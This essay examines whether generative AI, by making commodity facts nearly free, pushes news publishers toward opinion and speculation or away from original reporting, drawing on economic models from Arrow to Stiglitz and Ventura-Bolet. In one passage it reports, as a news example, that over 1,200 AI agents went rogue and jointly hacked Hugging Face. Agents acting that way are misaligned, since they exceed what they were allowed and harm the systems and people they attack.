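# When AI Makes Facts Cheap: Does News Move Toward Opinion, Prediction and Speculation?

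## What does AI make cheap, and what does it leave expensive?

News organisations publish both commodity information and original reporting. Commodity information consists of facts that many suppliers can provide interchangeably, such as a football score, a central bank's new interest rate or the text of a law, so no one can charge much for them. Original reporting establishes facts that were not previously public, through interviews, documents, observation or data. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which write text on request, have brought the cost of restating and delivering commodity information close to zero, but have reduced the cost of original reporting far less.

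Journalists and economists disagree about how publishers will respond. One hypothesis is that publishers will turn to opinion, prediction and attention-seeking speculation because plain facts no longer earn them money. Others expect publishers to invest more in exclusive stories, shrink or close.

### Five steps, from finding a fact to answering a question

Producing news involves finding facts, verifying them, writing them up, distributing them and, increasingly, using them to answer readers' questions. How much AI saves at each step depends on where a fact starts out, for example in a ruling that a court posts on its website or in an internal document that an employee leaks to a reporter.

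| Step | Ruling on a court's website | Leaked internal document |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Software checks the site all day | An employee has to decide to trust a reporter, which can take months |
| Verifying | Software compares the draft with the court's own text | Reporters have to establish that the document is genuine, seek comment and take legal advice |
| Writing up | Seconds, for a fraction of a cent | Much the same, though an editor may need to decide what to withhold |
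| Distributing | Almost free, in any language | Almost free, in any language |
| Answering questions | Almost free | Almost free, once the story is out |

The leak is expensive only in the first two rows. Once the leak is published, its facts are as easy to copy as the court's, and a rival can publish its own version within minutes without spending anything on the source or the lawyer.

A scoop by RuntimeWire seems to contradict the first row. The technologist Ryan Merket founded the US site in May 2026, and it runs on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). At a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI disclosed that over 1,200 of its own agents had gone rogue and worked together to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports that RuntimeWire published the story three hours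 before the magazine Wired, although RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference. The first version went live about six minutes after Merket fed a transcript into the system.

But a person, not the software, found the fact. According to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, Merket was scrolling through X when he noticed a photo, posted by OpenAI's president, with a QR code that led to the conference's live captions. OpenAI's staff had already stated the fact aloud to an audience, and Merket judged it newsworthy. The agents then cross-referenced, drafted, edited and checked the story in six minutes.

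AI makes it easier to find facts that are public but that nobody has read. The media journalist Ulrike Langer (2026) describes how Andy Sullivan, an editor at the news agency Reuters, loaded a thousand-page tax and spending bill into the agency's internal AI platform and asked how the bill would affect electric-vehicle subsidies and rural hospitals. Previously, Sullivan would have read the table of contents and guessed. Sullivan also built a bot that checks roughly 200 US regulatory filings three times a day and sends a digest to 25 or 30 colleagues, and it has produced "a few scoops". A newsroom without the bot might have missed these discoveries, but they are all facts that some official had already written down and published. These tools don't give reporters the same help with an unrecorded meeting or a document that its owners want to keep private.

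AI has also made some verification cheap, such as checking one text against another, but other kinds remain expensive. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, AI agents choose and write the stories, separate AI verifiers can block them, and the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, reviews nothing before it appears. Kahn also reports that the site's charter prohibits crime and court reporting and forbids medical advice. The site could summarise a court ruling for almost nothing, but it refuses to because a mistake about a defendant can do serious harm and Salmeri is answerable for it. AI does not reduce that liability. RuntimeWire deals with expensive verification by holding a story when the evidence is thin, which is sensible, but it means that the stories needing the most work go unpublished.

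AI tools also introduce errors. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, identifies hallucination (plausible statements that the source text does not contain) as a major risk of using language models to summarise documents, which is one of their dominant uses in newsrooms. Sullivan, at Reuters, estimates that a working prototype takes a few hours to build, while a tool that colleagues can trust takes several months.

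The cost of writing up stories has fallen the most. NewsEngine, a vendor of automated news sites, advertises more than 300 articles a day across ten sites for about $0.90 in AI charges, or 0.3 cents an article. It says the whole operation costs under $40 a month. NewsEngine has an incentive to make these figures look good, and they include no payment to the people who found the facts, since the articles draw on stories that other outlets have already published. As for quality, Gizmodo's reviewer found RuntimeWire's scoop to be a flat play-by-play without investigative depth.

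Distribution was cheap before AI. The economist Matthew Gentzkow said in a Nieman Lab interview, *Clark Medal winner Matthew Gentzkow says the Internet hasn’t changed news* (2014), that anyone could easily put up a website but original reporting was still very expensive. AI makes it possible to produce an unlimited number of versions of a report. The French newspaper Le Monde uses OpenAI's models to speed up translation, according to OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI*. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) notes that language models also adapt a single report for different readers. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* describes tools such as ChatGPT Pulse, which assemble personal briefings from a user's calendar, emails and interests.

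Answering readers' questions has changed the most in kind. A reader who wanted to know whether a court ruling affected her own lease used to need a lawyer, or a journalist who wrote about leases. Now Vera, an AI assistant run by the publisher PRISA, answers questions from subscribers to the Spanish newspaper El País, and general chatbots answer anyone. When a reader asks an AI company's chatbot, that company gets the visit instead of the publisher. Publishers' traffic from search has already fallen steeply.

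Restating facts is therefore becoming nearly free, but finding them largely is not. OpenAI has helped pay for new local newsrooms at Axios, and CJR observes that the company needed the information that local news produces. The motive was partly public relations (Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said the AI companies "need some wins"), so the deal is weak evidence of what the facts are worth to OpenAI, but better evidence that someone still has to gather them.

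### Why information is hard to sell

Cheap copying threatens the expensive steps because information has some odd properties as a product. Arrow (1962) described them in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, where he asked whether competitive markets would fund enough invention, and his argument applies to news with little change.

The first copy of a news story costs a lot to produce, and each further copy costs almost nothing. If a story costs *F* to report and *c* to deliver to each reader, a publisher with *n* readers breaks even at a price of *F/n + c*. Suppose an investigation costs $60,000, delivery costs nothing and 100,000 people will read it. The publisher needs 60 cents from each reader. A rival that spends 0.3 cents restating the findings can profit at almost any price, and competition between two such rivals pushes the price toward zero. If they take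 half the readers, the original publisher needs $1.20 from each remaining reader, which will drive more of them away. *Bundling Information Goods*, an analysis from the early commercial internet, describes the dilemma. A price of zero lets everyone who values a copy have one, but it brings in nothing to repay the cost of development.

The seller also cannot easily prevent copying. Arrow pointed out that any one buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps only in part, because it is hard to define an item of information precisely and distinguish it from similar ones. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts. Economists call a good like this a public good, meaning that one person's use does not reduce what is left for others and the supplier cannot exclude people who have not paid.

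Then there is the buyer's difficulty. A reader cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and once she has it she no longer needs to pay. Arrow called this a fundamental paradox. Bakker (2014), in *How They Made News Pay*, traces how news agencies such as Reuters and Havas coped with it from the nineteenth century on, chiefly by selling subscriptions to a continuous service, so that customers paid before they knew what the news would be. Some newspapers formed cooperatives and owned the agency themselves. Bakker's history also contains an early case of cheap copies pressing on price. In seventeenth-century Britain some noblemen paid a newsletter writer £20 a year. By the end of the century weekly newsletters cost between £3 and £6 a year, and Bakker credits the spread of printed news with keeping prices down. (The two figures may not describe the same service.)

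The blog post *hal varian on information goods presaging a discussion on news* (2009) reproduces a passage in which the economist Hal Varian explains how sellers of information escape price competition. He says they seldom offer the same thing, because they differentiate their products from those of their rivals. A publisher can do this with a fact nobody else has, but the advantage lasts only until somebody restates it, and AI has shortened that time to minutes.

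None of this harms readers today. Arrow said explicitly that the difficulty of owning information is an advantage when spreading information that already exists. Any harm comes later, when information goes ungathered because nobody pays for it.

### How advertising and bundling paid for reporting

For most of the twentieth century, newspapers got around the problem by charging advertisers. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) calls this arrangement, in which news attracted readers and readers attracted advertisers, a "peculiar, but workable" solution. Readers paid one low price for a bundle of sport, weather, comics, classified advertisements and city council reports, so someone who bought the paper to find a used car helped pay for the council reporter even if they never read about the council.

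The arrangement had a weakness from the start, since advertisers paid to reach readers and did not particularly care whether the news was good. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet concede that entertainment, and later partisan identity, drew audiences better than informative coverage did.

Craigslist, the free website for classified advertisements, took away one part of the newspaper bundle. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) used the site's arrival in different US counties at different times between 1995 and 2009 to separate its effect from the internet's other effects on newspapers. They found that local papers then lost a significant number of newsroom and management staff, disproportionately editors who covered politics, and that the papers covered politics less and lost readers, who did not make up the difference with news from elsewhere.

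Craigslist took the revenue that paid for reporting, and reporting shrank even though it copied no news stories and restating facts was no easier than before. This makes AI's effect harder to test, because much of the decline in newsrooms came before AI and has another cause. The Craigslist case also suggests that a publisher under pressure may cut coverage without replacing it.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

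Coverage of the court ruling can include four kinds of claim. "The court ruled against the company on Tuesday" is a fact, a claim that people can check when it appears. "The ruling is a disgrace" is an opinion, a judgement that readers value partly for whose it is and whether they share it. "The appeal will fail" is a prediction, which anyone can score once the appeal is over. "Somebody must have pressured the judge" is engagement-driven conjecture if it is published without evidence to attract engagement, meaning measured attention such as clicks, comments and shares.

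Speculative content covers opinion, prediction and conjecture, whose main claims nobody can check at the time of publication. Some of it is useful. Readers can use predictions from a forecaster with a long public record, and a columnist may explain a ruling better than a news report does. A move toward prediction might even leave the public better informed. Conjecture is more worrying because its claims may never be tested.

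The hypothesis is that as AI drives the cost of restating known facts toward zero, publishers can no longer earn a living from commodity information, so they move money and staff into speculative content, which then makes up a larger share of what people read and watch. Any of these steps could fail. Commodity news might keep an audience through habit or trust, publishers might spend the money elsewhere, or readers might not follow. The share of opinion can also rise without any publisher moving toward it, for example if half the reporters lose their jobs and the columnists stay. Nolan, in *Paying for News Is Cheaper Than Not Having It*, describes the end state as an "expanding universe of commentary that is about a shrinking universe of actual information".

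Matt Pearce, a former Los Angeles Times reporter and union president, recently expressed the worry in his essay *Who really pays to produce information?*, which compares journalists to honeybees and AI to a robot that delivers honey faster by smashing the hives. In *The simple economic paradox wrecking the news*, he asks why social platforms have been so much better at producing opinion commentators than quality news providers. He answers that the more efficiently a market spreads information, the less anyone gains by gathering it.

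The same pressure could also lead publishers to spend more on reporting exclusive facts, the only kind still scarce. Reuters says it wants to use the time AI saves for more original journalism, such as scoops, investigations and photographs that nobody else has, but so far this is only an aim. The newsroom strategist Dietmar Schantin, interviewed for Editor and Publisher's *Are newsrooms using AI to solve the wrong problem?* (2026), thinks that using AI to produce more content at lower cost could speed up the crisis, and that human journalism could become more valuable than ever. Publishers might also produce less, as the local papers did after Craigslist, or leave the business.

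Fang, in *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, expects value to concentrate in premium brands and in enormous low-margin suppliers of commodity information, leaving less for the publishers in between, where most now sit. Fang is still hopeful about demand, and thinks AI will make it worthwhile to cover subjects that were once too expensive to staff. Caswell, in *On the cusp of abundance?*, goes further and imagines a billionaire who employs some 200 reporters and editors for private use, then suggests that AI agents could soon give hundreds of millions of people something similar. Much of that staff reads reports, follows speeches and searches social media, which agents can already do. But the billionaire also pays dozens of freelancers to report on the ground, and Caswell does not explain what would replace them.

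An AI system can write a column about the court ruling, or a forecast of the appeal, for the same fraction of a cent as a summary, so cost alone gives publishers no reason to prefer opinion to fact. The hypothesis also depends on readers caring more about who is judging or forecasting than about who tells them the score.

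## Why would cheap facts push publishers toward opinion?

Economists have studied this question mainly through work on media bias and on differentiation, which Varian described as a way to escape price competition. Their work suggests two reasons publishers might move toward opinion. Rivals can copy facts more easily than they can copy a columnist, so opinion can keep its price when the price of facts falls. Cheaper facts also make commentary cheaper to produce, because commentators need facts to comment on.

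### Escaping price competition

Two newspapers that sell interchangeable reports of the same court ruling will undercut each other until the price is almost nothing, which economists call Bertrand competition. A free AI summary brings the price to zero at once. But suppose one newspaper adds a column by a lawyer who condemns the ruling, and the other adds one by a trade unionist who welcomes it. A reader who enjoys the lawyer's columns will not switch to save five cents, so both newspapers can charge something.

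*Information or Opinion?* (Anand, Di Tella and Galetovic, 2007) models outlets that choose a position among readers with different views. When readers can fully verify every fact in a news item, outlets report it without slant, and the market works like any other market for information. When most of the item is hard to verify, readers may also care about opinion, and outlets offer different versions of the story. More competition does not generally reduce bias in this model, unless the facts also become easier to verify or readers' views move closer together.

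AI could push publishers toward opinion or away from it. It takes the profit out of verifiable news, which leaves outlets with the unverifiable part to sell. But it also makes some claims easier to verify, since a reader can ask a chatbot to compare a column with the court ruling it discusses, and easier verification is one of the conditions under which Anand and colleagues expect less bias. Outlets that want to be different then have a reason to move toward claims a chatbot can't check, such as a claim that somebody pressured the judge.

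Outlets can also differentiate themselves without printing opinion, because no outlet can print every fact and each must choose which to include. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares three accounts of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News began by reporting that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times mentioned that Iraqis disputed the death toll and were angry. Al Jazeera wrote that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians. All three could be accurate. The survey calls this selection "filtering" and distinguishes it from "distortion", in which an outlet misreports or withholds what it knows.

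Readers who only want to make good decisions can reasonably pay for filtering, but they have no reason to pay for distortion. For example, someone who leans right and would vote left only on strong evidence is well served by an outlet that recommends the left only when the evidence is strong. Distortion sells when readers also enjoy having their views confirmed. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of such readers, two newspapers take positions more extreme than those of their most extreme readers, because being far apart reduces price competition. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* compares them to sellers at opposite ends of a beach, who can charge more because customers don't want to walk to the other end.

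Outlets may gain from being less informative even when accuracy costs nothing and nobody wants slanted news. *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025) models two broadcasters whose viewers want to learn about the world and to know what their neighbours think, so that they can talk to them. (In a Pew survey, 72% of US adults said they follow the news partly because they enjoy talking about it.) If both broadcasters report perfectly, viewers choose mostly on price and profits are low. If one adds errors, it loses some viewers, but those who stay watch partly to learn what its other viewers believe, which they can't learn as well from the accurate rival. This makes them less sensitive to price, so the broadcaster can charge more.

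Suppose that a tenth of viewers will only ever watch one of the broadcasters, and that each viewer talks to people within a tenth of the market on either side. Under Jann and Schottmüller's formula for normally distributed errors, accurate reporting by both broadcasters breaks down once viewers put more than 1.2 times as much weight on predicting their neighbours' views as on being right. This threshold depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If one of the two is a public broadcaster that gives away perfect news, the threshold for the private one triples to 3.6. A chatbot that gave accurate news for free would put private outlets in a similar position, so they could still gain from inaccuracy, though less often.

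This model comes closest of the differentiation models to the worry about guesswork, because its outlets add error. However, it only shows that this can happen, and Jann and Schottmüller say they did not design it to make testable predictions. They cite mixed evidence on whether competition lowers quality. A study of French local newspapers found that it did, while research on newspapers entering US markets around 1900 supports the older view that competition keeps reporting honest.

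Competition can also change which facts outlets report. Perego and Yuksel (2021), in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, give the example of a healthcare bill that might improve the quality of care, widen the budget deficit and extend coverage to more people. Information about quality is "vertical" because everyone wants better care, while information about deficits and redistribution is "horizontal" because readers disagree about them. Each outlet has a limited number of journalists and pages to divide among the three topics. With few outlets, each needs a broad audience and covers quality heavily. As more outlets enter, each serves a narrower group and gives more of its space to what that group cares about.

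The outlets in this model have no political agenda, and each reader is better informed about her own concerns at a lower price. Yet Perego and Yuksel find that in a large enough society everyone is worse off. Readers learn about different parts of the bill before they vote on it, so they disagree more, and each is affected by a result that the others' votes helped to decide.

### Facts as raw material for commentary

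A columnist who writes about the court ruling has to find out what the court decided, what earlier courts said and how the company responded. If this research takes three hours and the writing takes one, using AI to cut the research to fifteen minutes would shorten the work from four hours to an hour and a quarter. An investigation that takes 200 hours, 20 of them background reading, would be only about 18 hours shorter, because AI cannot win a source's trust. In the time one investigation takes, a newsroom that could once produce 50 columns could now produce about 145.

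These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect holds whenever known facts make up a larger part of the cost of a column than of an investigation. The Reuters tool that answered an editor's questions about a thousand-page bill would save a columnist just as much time. It would also help people who have never worked in a newsroom. A retired judge with a newsletter, for example, can now comment on a dozen rulings a week.

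Readers may want more commentary, too. Someone who gets the text of a ruling for free may look for a person to explain it. Eliaz and Spiegler (2024), in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, treat facts and explanations as products that work together. An outlet supplies information along with a narrative, an account of what causes what, which readers use to interpret the information. In their example, a financial news outlet for small investors might report that a sector is growing and encourage readers to think that their returns depend on how actively they manage their money. A reader who accepts both will buy shares in the sector, overlooking the possibility that the price already reflects the growth.

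Eliaz and Spiegler assume that outlets gain engagement (roughly, attention) by giving readers hope. When a single outlet serves identical readers, the most profitable package combines the false narrative that only the reader's own actions matter with news that always reports good developments correctly but sometimes misrepresents bad ones. That supports the idea that facts and commentary sell together, although the facts are distorted. But when a single platform serves readers with varied preferences, its best strategy in one version of the model is to supply no information and offer two opposite narratives, which split readers into two camps. When many small outlets compete instead, some readers get the true narrative with complete information. Information is free to supply throughout the model, so cheap facts evidently do not guarantee that commentators will use them.

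Cheaper research also does little for a publisher's income if every rival gets the same saving. Readers won't have more time to read if columnists write three times as many columns, and an AI system can write a passable column by itself. Plain commentary could therefore lose its price just as plain facts did, leaving money only for the writers whom readers seek out by name. Differentiation gives established publishers a reason to move into opinion, while cheaper research increases the amount of commentary but doesn't determine who will produce it or whether anyone will pay for it. Either could explain a rise in the number of opinion articles. Commentators who depend on other people's reporting will also have less to discuss if fewer people gather new facts.

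### Liu and Zhu's model of AI

*AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) adds AI to Perego and Yuksel's model, which makes it the most direct theoretical test of the differentiation argument. Its example of a news event is the launch of a plant-based food. The food's nutrition and safety are vertical because they matter to everyone. Its environmental sourcing and its use in cooking are horizontal because some readers care about one and some about the other.

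Each content producer has a fixed informational capacity. It puts a share *x* into vertical information and the remaining 1 − *x* into a mixture of horizontal topics. Liu and Zhu justify the fixed limit by arguing that AI lowers the cost of generating content but doesn't raise the amount a reader can absorb from one piece. They place readers evenly around a circle according to their horizontal interests, and each producer aims at one point on it. A reader at angle *t* = 0 from that point shares the producer's interests exactly, while a reader at 90 degrees gets nothing from its horizontal coverage.

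Readers want information because they have a decision to make, such as whether to buy the food. On average the purchase is worth nothing to them, and information helps because it lets them buy only when the food probably suits them. The value of a producer's report to a reader is

*v* = λ|γ√*x* + √(1−*x*)·cos *t*|

γ measures how much readers care about vertical relative to horizontal information, and λ is a constant, 1/(2√π) or about 0.28, that scales every value equally. The expression between the bars measures the overlap between what the producer covers and what the reader cares about. Vertical coverage adds the same amount for every reader, while horizontal coverage adds more the closer a reader is to the producer's point.

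AI has a reliability α. With probability α it recovers everything about the event, and otherwise it produces a plausible answer that has nothing to do with the event. Readers know α but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so they discount every answer by that factor. The value of AI is then the same for all readers:

*v*_AI = αλ√(2(γ²+1))

AI is free, and each reader uses either AI or one producer. A producer can charge each reader a different price. These prices represent targeted advertising as well as subscriptions. The most a producer can charge a reader is how much more she values its report than her best alternative, either another producer or AI.

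A producer therefore chooses *x* to make its report as valuable as possible to the readers it expects to keep. Raising *x* helps all of them through the vertical term and costs them something through the horizontal one. If the producer serves everyone within an angle *T* of its point, measured in radians, and γ is 1, the two effects balance at

*x* = 1/(1 + (sin *T*/*T*)²)

The ratio sin *T*/*T* is the average of cos *t* across the audience, and it measures how closely the average reader's interests match the producer's. A narrower audience's interests match more closely, so the producer gives that audience less vertical information.

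Liu and Zhu find three phases as α rises. With two producers and γ equal to 1, AI makes no difference until α reaches about 0.15. From there to about 0.42, AI lowers prices but attracts no readers. Each producer's closest followers gain first. They had been paying the most because the rival producer was a poor substitute for them, and free AI gives them a better alternative. Producers charge them less to keep them, but don't change their coverage. Above 0.42, readers halfway between the two producers start to leave for AI even at a price of zero. The producers then lose their reason to appeal to those readers and shift capacity to horizontal information.

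If α = 0.6, each of the two producers serves readers up to 90 degrees away without AI, and the formula gives *x* of about 0.71. With AI, readers more than about 47 degrees away leave, and *x* falls to about 0.56. Each producer keeps 52% of its readers. It would have kept slightly more without changing its coverage, but by specialising it earns about 14% more from those who stay.

The effect shrinks quickly as producers are added:

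| Producers | *x* without AI | *x* with α = 0.6 | α at which readers start to leave | Readers each producer keeps at α = 0.6 | Fall in revenue per producer at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 52% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 78% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 100% | 59% |

The figures match what Liu and Zhu prove in general (their Proposition 1). Producers keep the same points on the circle whatever α is, and vertical coverage falls only after AI starts taking readers. The fall grows with α and shrinks with the number of producers. Crowded markets have already specialised, so AI changes them less. That makes the model more relevant to a town with two newspapers than to national politics, where readers can choose among hundreds of outlets. Liu and Zhu also prove that the more readers care about vertical information, the more reliable AI has to be before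 it changes coverage. With γ at 2 and two producers, readers start to leave at an α of about 0.603, so an AI with α = 0.6 would not change coverage.

The third phase ends at an α of about 0.71, when AI is worth as much to every reader as a report written for exactly her interests. Beyond that, producers in the model have nothing left to sell. Liu and Zhu do not estimate α for any real system, so we cannot tell from the model which phase a market is in.

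One of three extensions to the model measures how closely readers' evaluations of the event agree, using the average correlation between two readers picked at random. In the two-producer example, this correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.23. Part of the fall comes from the assumption that AI users get independent answers, so their errors differ. If all users got the same answer, the correlation would fall only to about 0.30, so the result does not depend entirely on that assumption.

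Another extension lets AI tailor its answer to each reader. This has the same effect as dividing α by √2, so with two producers AI must reach a reliability of about 0.60, instead of 0.42, before it takes any readers. The tailored answer is worth less because Liu and Zhu add random error to the delivery of personalised answers but not general ones, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether personalisation helps publishers.

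In the last extension, AI draws on producers' work, so it becomes more reliable when they publish more vertical information. This gives producers another reason to publish less of it, since each useful common fact improves a free competitor. They may cut back before losing any readers, as soon as AI is good enough to hold down their prices. One producer among many would gain little from cutting back, because its own coverage has only a small effect on the AI.

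### How far the model supports the hypothesis

The paper's title refers to polarization, but the horizontal information in the model is true and useful. The food magazine that moves toward sustainability publishes accurate facts about sourcing and fewer facts about safety. It does not publish guesses, and its readers do not want flattery. The result therefore shows that AI can make publishers specialise, but not that it makes them speculate. Opinion fits the horizontal category fairly well, since readers value an opinion according to whether they share it. Prediction fits less well, because a good forecast of whether a food will be recalled would help everyone.

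Specialisation also does readers no harm within the model. In the example with two producers, a reader's gain net of price was between 0.31λ and 0.84λ before AI, and afterwards it is 1.2λ for every reader, including those who stay with a producer. The case for harm rests instead on Perego and Yuksel's argument that people who know about different things make poor collective decisions.

The model may understate the change in some respects. In the model, each reader uses only one source, so a producer's closest followers still depend on it for the common facts, which is why *x* never falls below one half when γ is 1. Real readers can ask a chatbot what the court decided and then read a columnist on whether it was right, so producers would have much less reason to include the common facts for anyone. But a publisher that uses AI to produce several versions of each story could offer common facts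 to everybody and specialised coverage to each group, which would loosen the capacity limit that drives the result.

Liu and Zhu point to some early evidence for their mechanism. Piano, which sells subscription software to publishers, reported that publishers' search traffic fell by 36% in 2025, while total audience fell by 9% and revenue by 16%. New-subscription revenue per remaining search visitor rose by 31%, which suggests that the visitors who left were less committed. Revenue still fell faster than audience, which fits the model's prediction that AI also lowers what publishers can earn from loyal readers, though a weak advertising market would produce the same pattern. A 2026 survey of 90 publishers by Digiday and Braze found that they were emphasising newsletters for members, podcasts, personalised content, and proprietary research and data. The emphasis on proprietary research and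 data is a move toward exclusive facts, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

No producer in the model can have a scoop, which would interest everyone and still differ from anything rivals offer, because any producer can cover the vertical part of an event. If exclusive facts were possible, a publisher could try to differentiate itself by spending more on reporting. The theory alone is not enough to determine whether a columnist or an investigation would be the better investment, because that depends partly on their relative costs, and the model has no production costs.

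It also leaves out reputation, since its readers know exactly how good each source is. Real readers have to judge, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005) explains that this can encourage slant because people think a source is more reliable when it agrees with what they already believe. The later survey by Gentzkow and colleagues gives a formula for a single outlet whose readers get no other evidence. If readers think a claim is 70% likely to be true and the outlet's own information is right 80% of the time, the outlet will suppress contrary findings about 21% of the time. If its information is right 95% of the time, that drops to about 6%. Slant also falls when readers soon learn the truth, as they do with sports results, weather and elections. AI that improves newsrooms' information, or helps readers check it, would therefore make slant less profitable. This effect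 is weakest for claims that nobody can check for years, such as the effect of a fiscal stimulus.

The model also fixes the number of producers, although an 89% fall in revenue would close most newspapers. If some closed, the survivors would not return to covering common facts. Once AI is taking readers, *x* depends only on α and γ, so at α = 0.6 it stays at about 0.56 whether two producers remain or three, and the closed outlet's readers mostly go to AI. Even in the extension where AI learns from producers, its reliability depends on the average mix of what they publish, not the amount, so AI gets no worse when a newspaper shuts. That assumption is hard to accept for facts that only the closed newspaper gathered.

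## Why might cheap facts lead to fewer new ones?

Liu and Zhu leave out the facts that a closed newspaper would have gone on to find, but other economists have built models around this loss. They start from the puzzle of why anyone in a stock market would pay for information that everybody else can see for free.

### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

Suppose an analyst spends $10,000 to establish that a company's new drug works, then buys the company's shares. The buying pushes up the price, and traders who spent nothing infer that someone has good news. If the price moves far enough to reflect everything the analyst learned, those traders know as much as the analyst, and the $10,000 has bought no advantage. Nobody would then pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would carry no information, and the first analyst to do some could make a large profit. The market therefore can't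 settle into a state where prices reveal everything or one where nobody does research.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, set out this paradox in 1980 and proposed a way out. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, such as a change in the number of shares on sale, and traders who have done no research can't tell the two kinds of movement apart. The price then reveals only part of what the analyst knows. Traders keep paying for research until the remaining advantage just covers its cost, which the two economists call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In the example they solve, the share of the analysts' knowledge that the price reveals is

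ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where *c* is the cost of the research, *a* is traders' aversion to risk, and *n* compares the part of the share's return that research can predict with the part that nobody can. If *n* is 1 and *a* times *c* is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of what analysts know. Halving the cost of research raises that to about 95%. Cheaper research therefore leaves the market better informed. The paradox arises from cheap copying, when people can see a result without paying for the work.

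An AI answer can reveal what a reporter found, much as a market price reveals an analyst's research, so the reader has no need to visit the newspaper. The chatbot's mistakes and omissions act like noise in the price, because they give readers a reason to go to the source. Publishers are also worse placed than analysts, because an analyst can trade on a discovery before telling anyone, while a publisher earns money by showing its discovery to people.

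### A stock of facts that goes out of date

Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the paper with Ventura-Bolet extends the 1980 argument to AI. In the model that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet published in September 2025, society holds a stock of true information, *Q*_T, and a stock of untrue information, *Q*_L. Producers add new items to each stock, and a share δ of each goes out of date in every period. The stock of true information therefore changes at the rate

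d*Q*_T/d*t* = *I*_T − δ*Q*_T

where *I*_T is the flow of new true items. A matching equation governs untrue items. Each producer's items are distinct, so copying happens only through intermediaries such as search engines and chatbots.

Readers don't pay for anything. They spend time on new information, and advertisers pay producers for the time readers spend with them directly. Some readers can tell true items from untrue ones and ignore the untrue ones. The rest cannot, and they spread their time across everything in proportion to how much of it there is. AI can change four quantities (λ and γ have different meanings here from those in Liu and Zhu's model):

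| Symbol | Meaning | Effect that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of readers' time that intermediaries capture | Rises |
| γ | How easily people can draw on existing information | Rises |
| θ | Cost of an untrue item relative to a true one, between 0 and 1 | Falls |
| ω | Share of readers who can tell true from untrue | Probably falls |

They are least sure about ω. AI helps people make convincing fakes, but it also helps readers check them. They assume the fakers are ahead but call this an open question.

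### Fewer visits, less reporting

In the simplest case nobody publishes untrue items. The flow of new facts is then

*I*_T = ((1 − λ)·*v*/*c*)^(1/(ε − σ))

Here *v* is the value of new facts to readers and *c* is the cost of producing them. σ determines how much longer people read when there is more news, and ε determines how fast a producer's costs rise as it publishes more. The paper's charts use an ε of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5, so the exponent is 1 and the flow of new facts is proportional to the producers' share of readers' time. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, that share falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the flow falls by a quarter if the stock of existing facts stays the same.

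The stock then starts to shrink, which changes the incentives again. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that *v*/*c* is low when people know very little, because reporters need background knowledge to find anything, and low again when people know a great deal, because few valuable facts remain. A society with a large stock therefore gains more from each new fact once the stock has shrunk a little. They use the formula *Q*³e^(−0.6*Q*) for this ratio, with δ at 0.75, which gives these long-run results:

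| λ | Long-run stock of facts | Change from λ = 0.2 | Stock below which reporting cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.18 | | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 5.67 | −8% | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 4.98 | −19% | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | −43% | 3.17 |
| 0.51 | 0 | −100% | No stock is large enough |

At first, each extra tenth of readers' time that intermediaries take has little effect. Once their share, λ, passes about 0.50, old facts go out of date faster than producers replace them, however large the stock is to begin with. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this information collapse. It can be avoided only if there is some stock size at which new facts arrive faster than old ones go out of date.

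The last column shows that a temporary shock could start a permanent decline even before that point. At a λ of 0.2, the shock would have to destroy three quarters of the stock, but at 0.5, losing one tenth would be enough.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose the numbers behind these thresholds to draw charts and have not estimated them for any news market, so the thresholds are not forecasts. I also find a sharp fall in reporting more plausible than a fall to zero, which follows from the assumption that new facts become prohibitively expensive to produce as the stock runs out. A reporter can sit through a council meeting and write down the vote with very little background knowledge.

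λ is also a number that they set from outside the model. They point out that a single AI company with no rivals would have a reason to keep λ down, since it needs producers to go on finding facts, while competing companies might not hold back. In Liu and Zhu's model, publishers can also lose income while λ is still zero, because free AI pushes their prices down before any reader leaves.

Whether intermediaries reduce visits to publishers depends on which of two effects is larger. The substitution effect occurs when a summary satisfies a reader who would otherwise have visited the publisher, and the expansion effect occurs when intermediaries make news easier to find and send publishers more readers. In a draft of their paper dated 15 September 2025, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet wrote that the evidence showed the substitution effect to be dominant. By 24 September they had removed that sentence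 and written that the outcome varies between types of information and producers.

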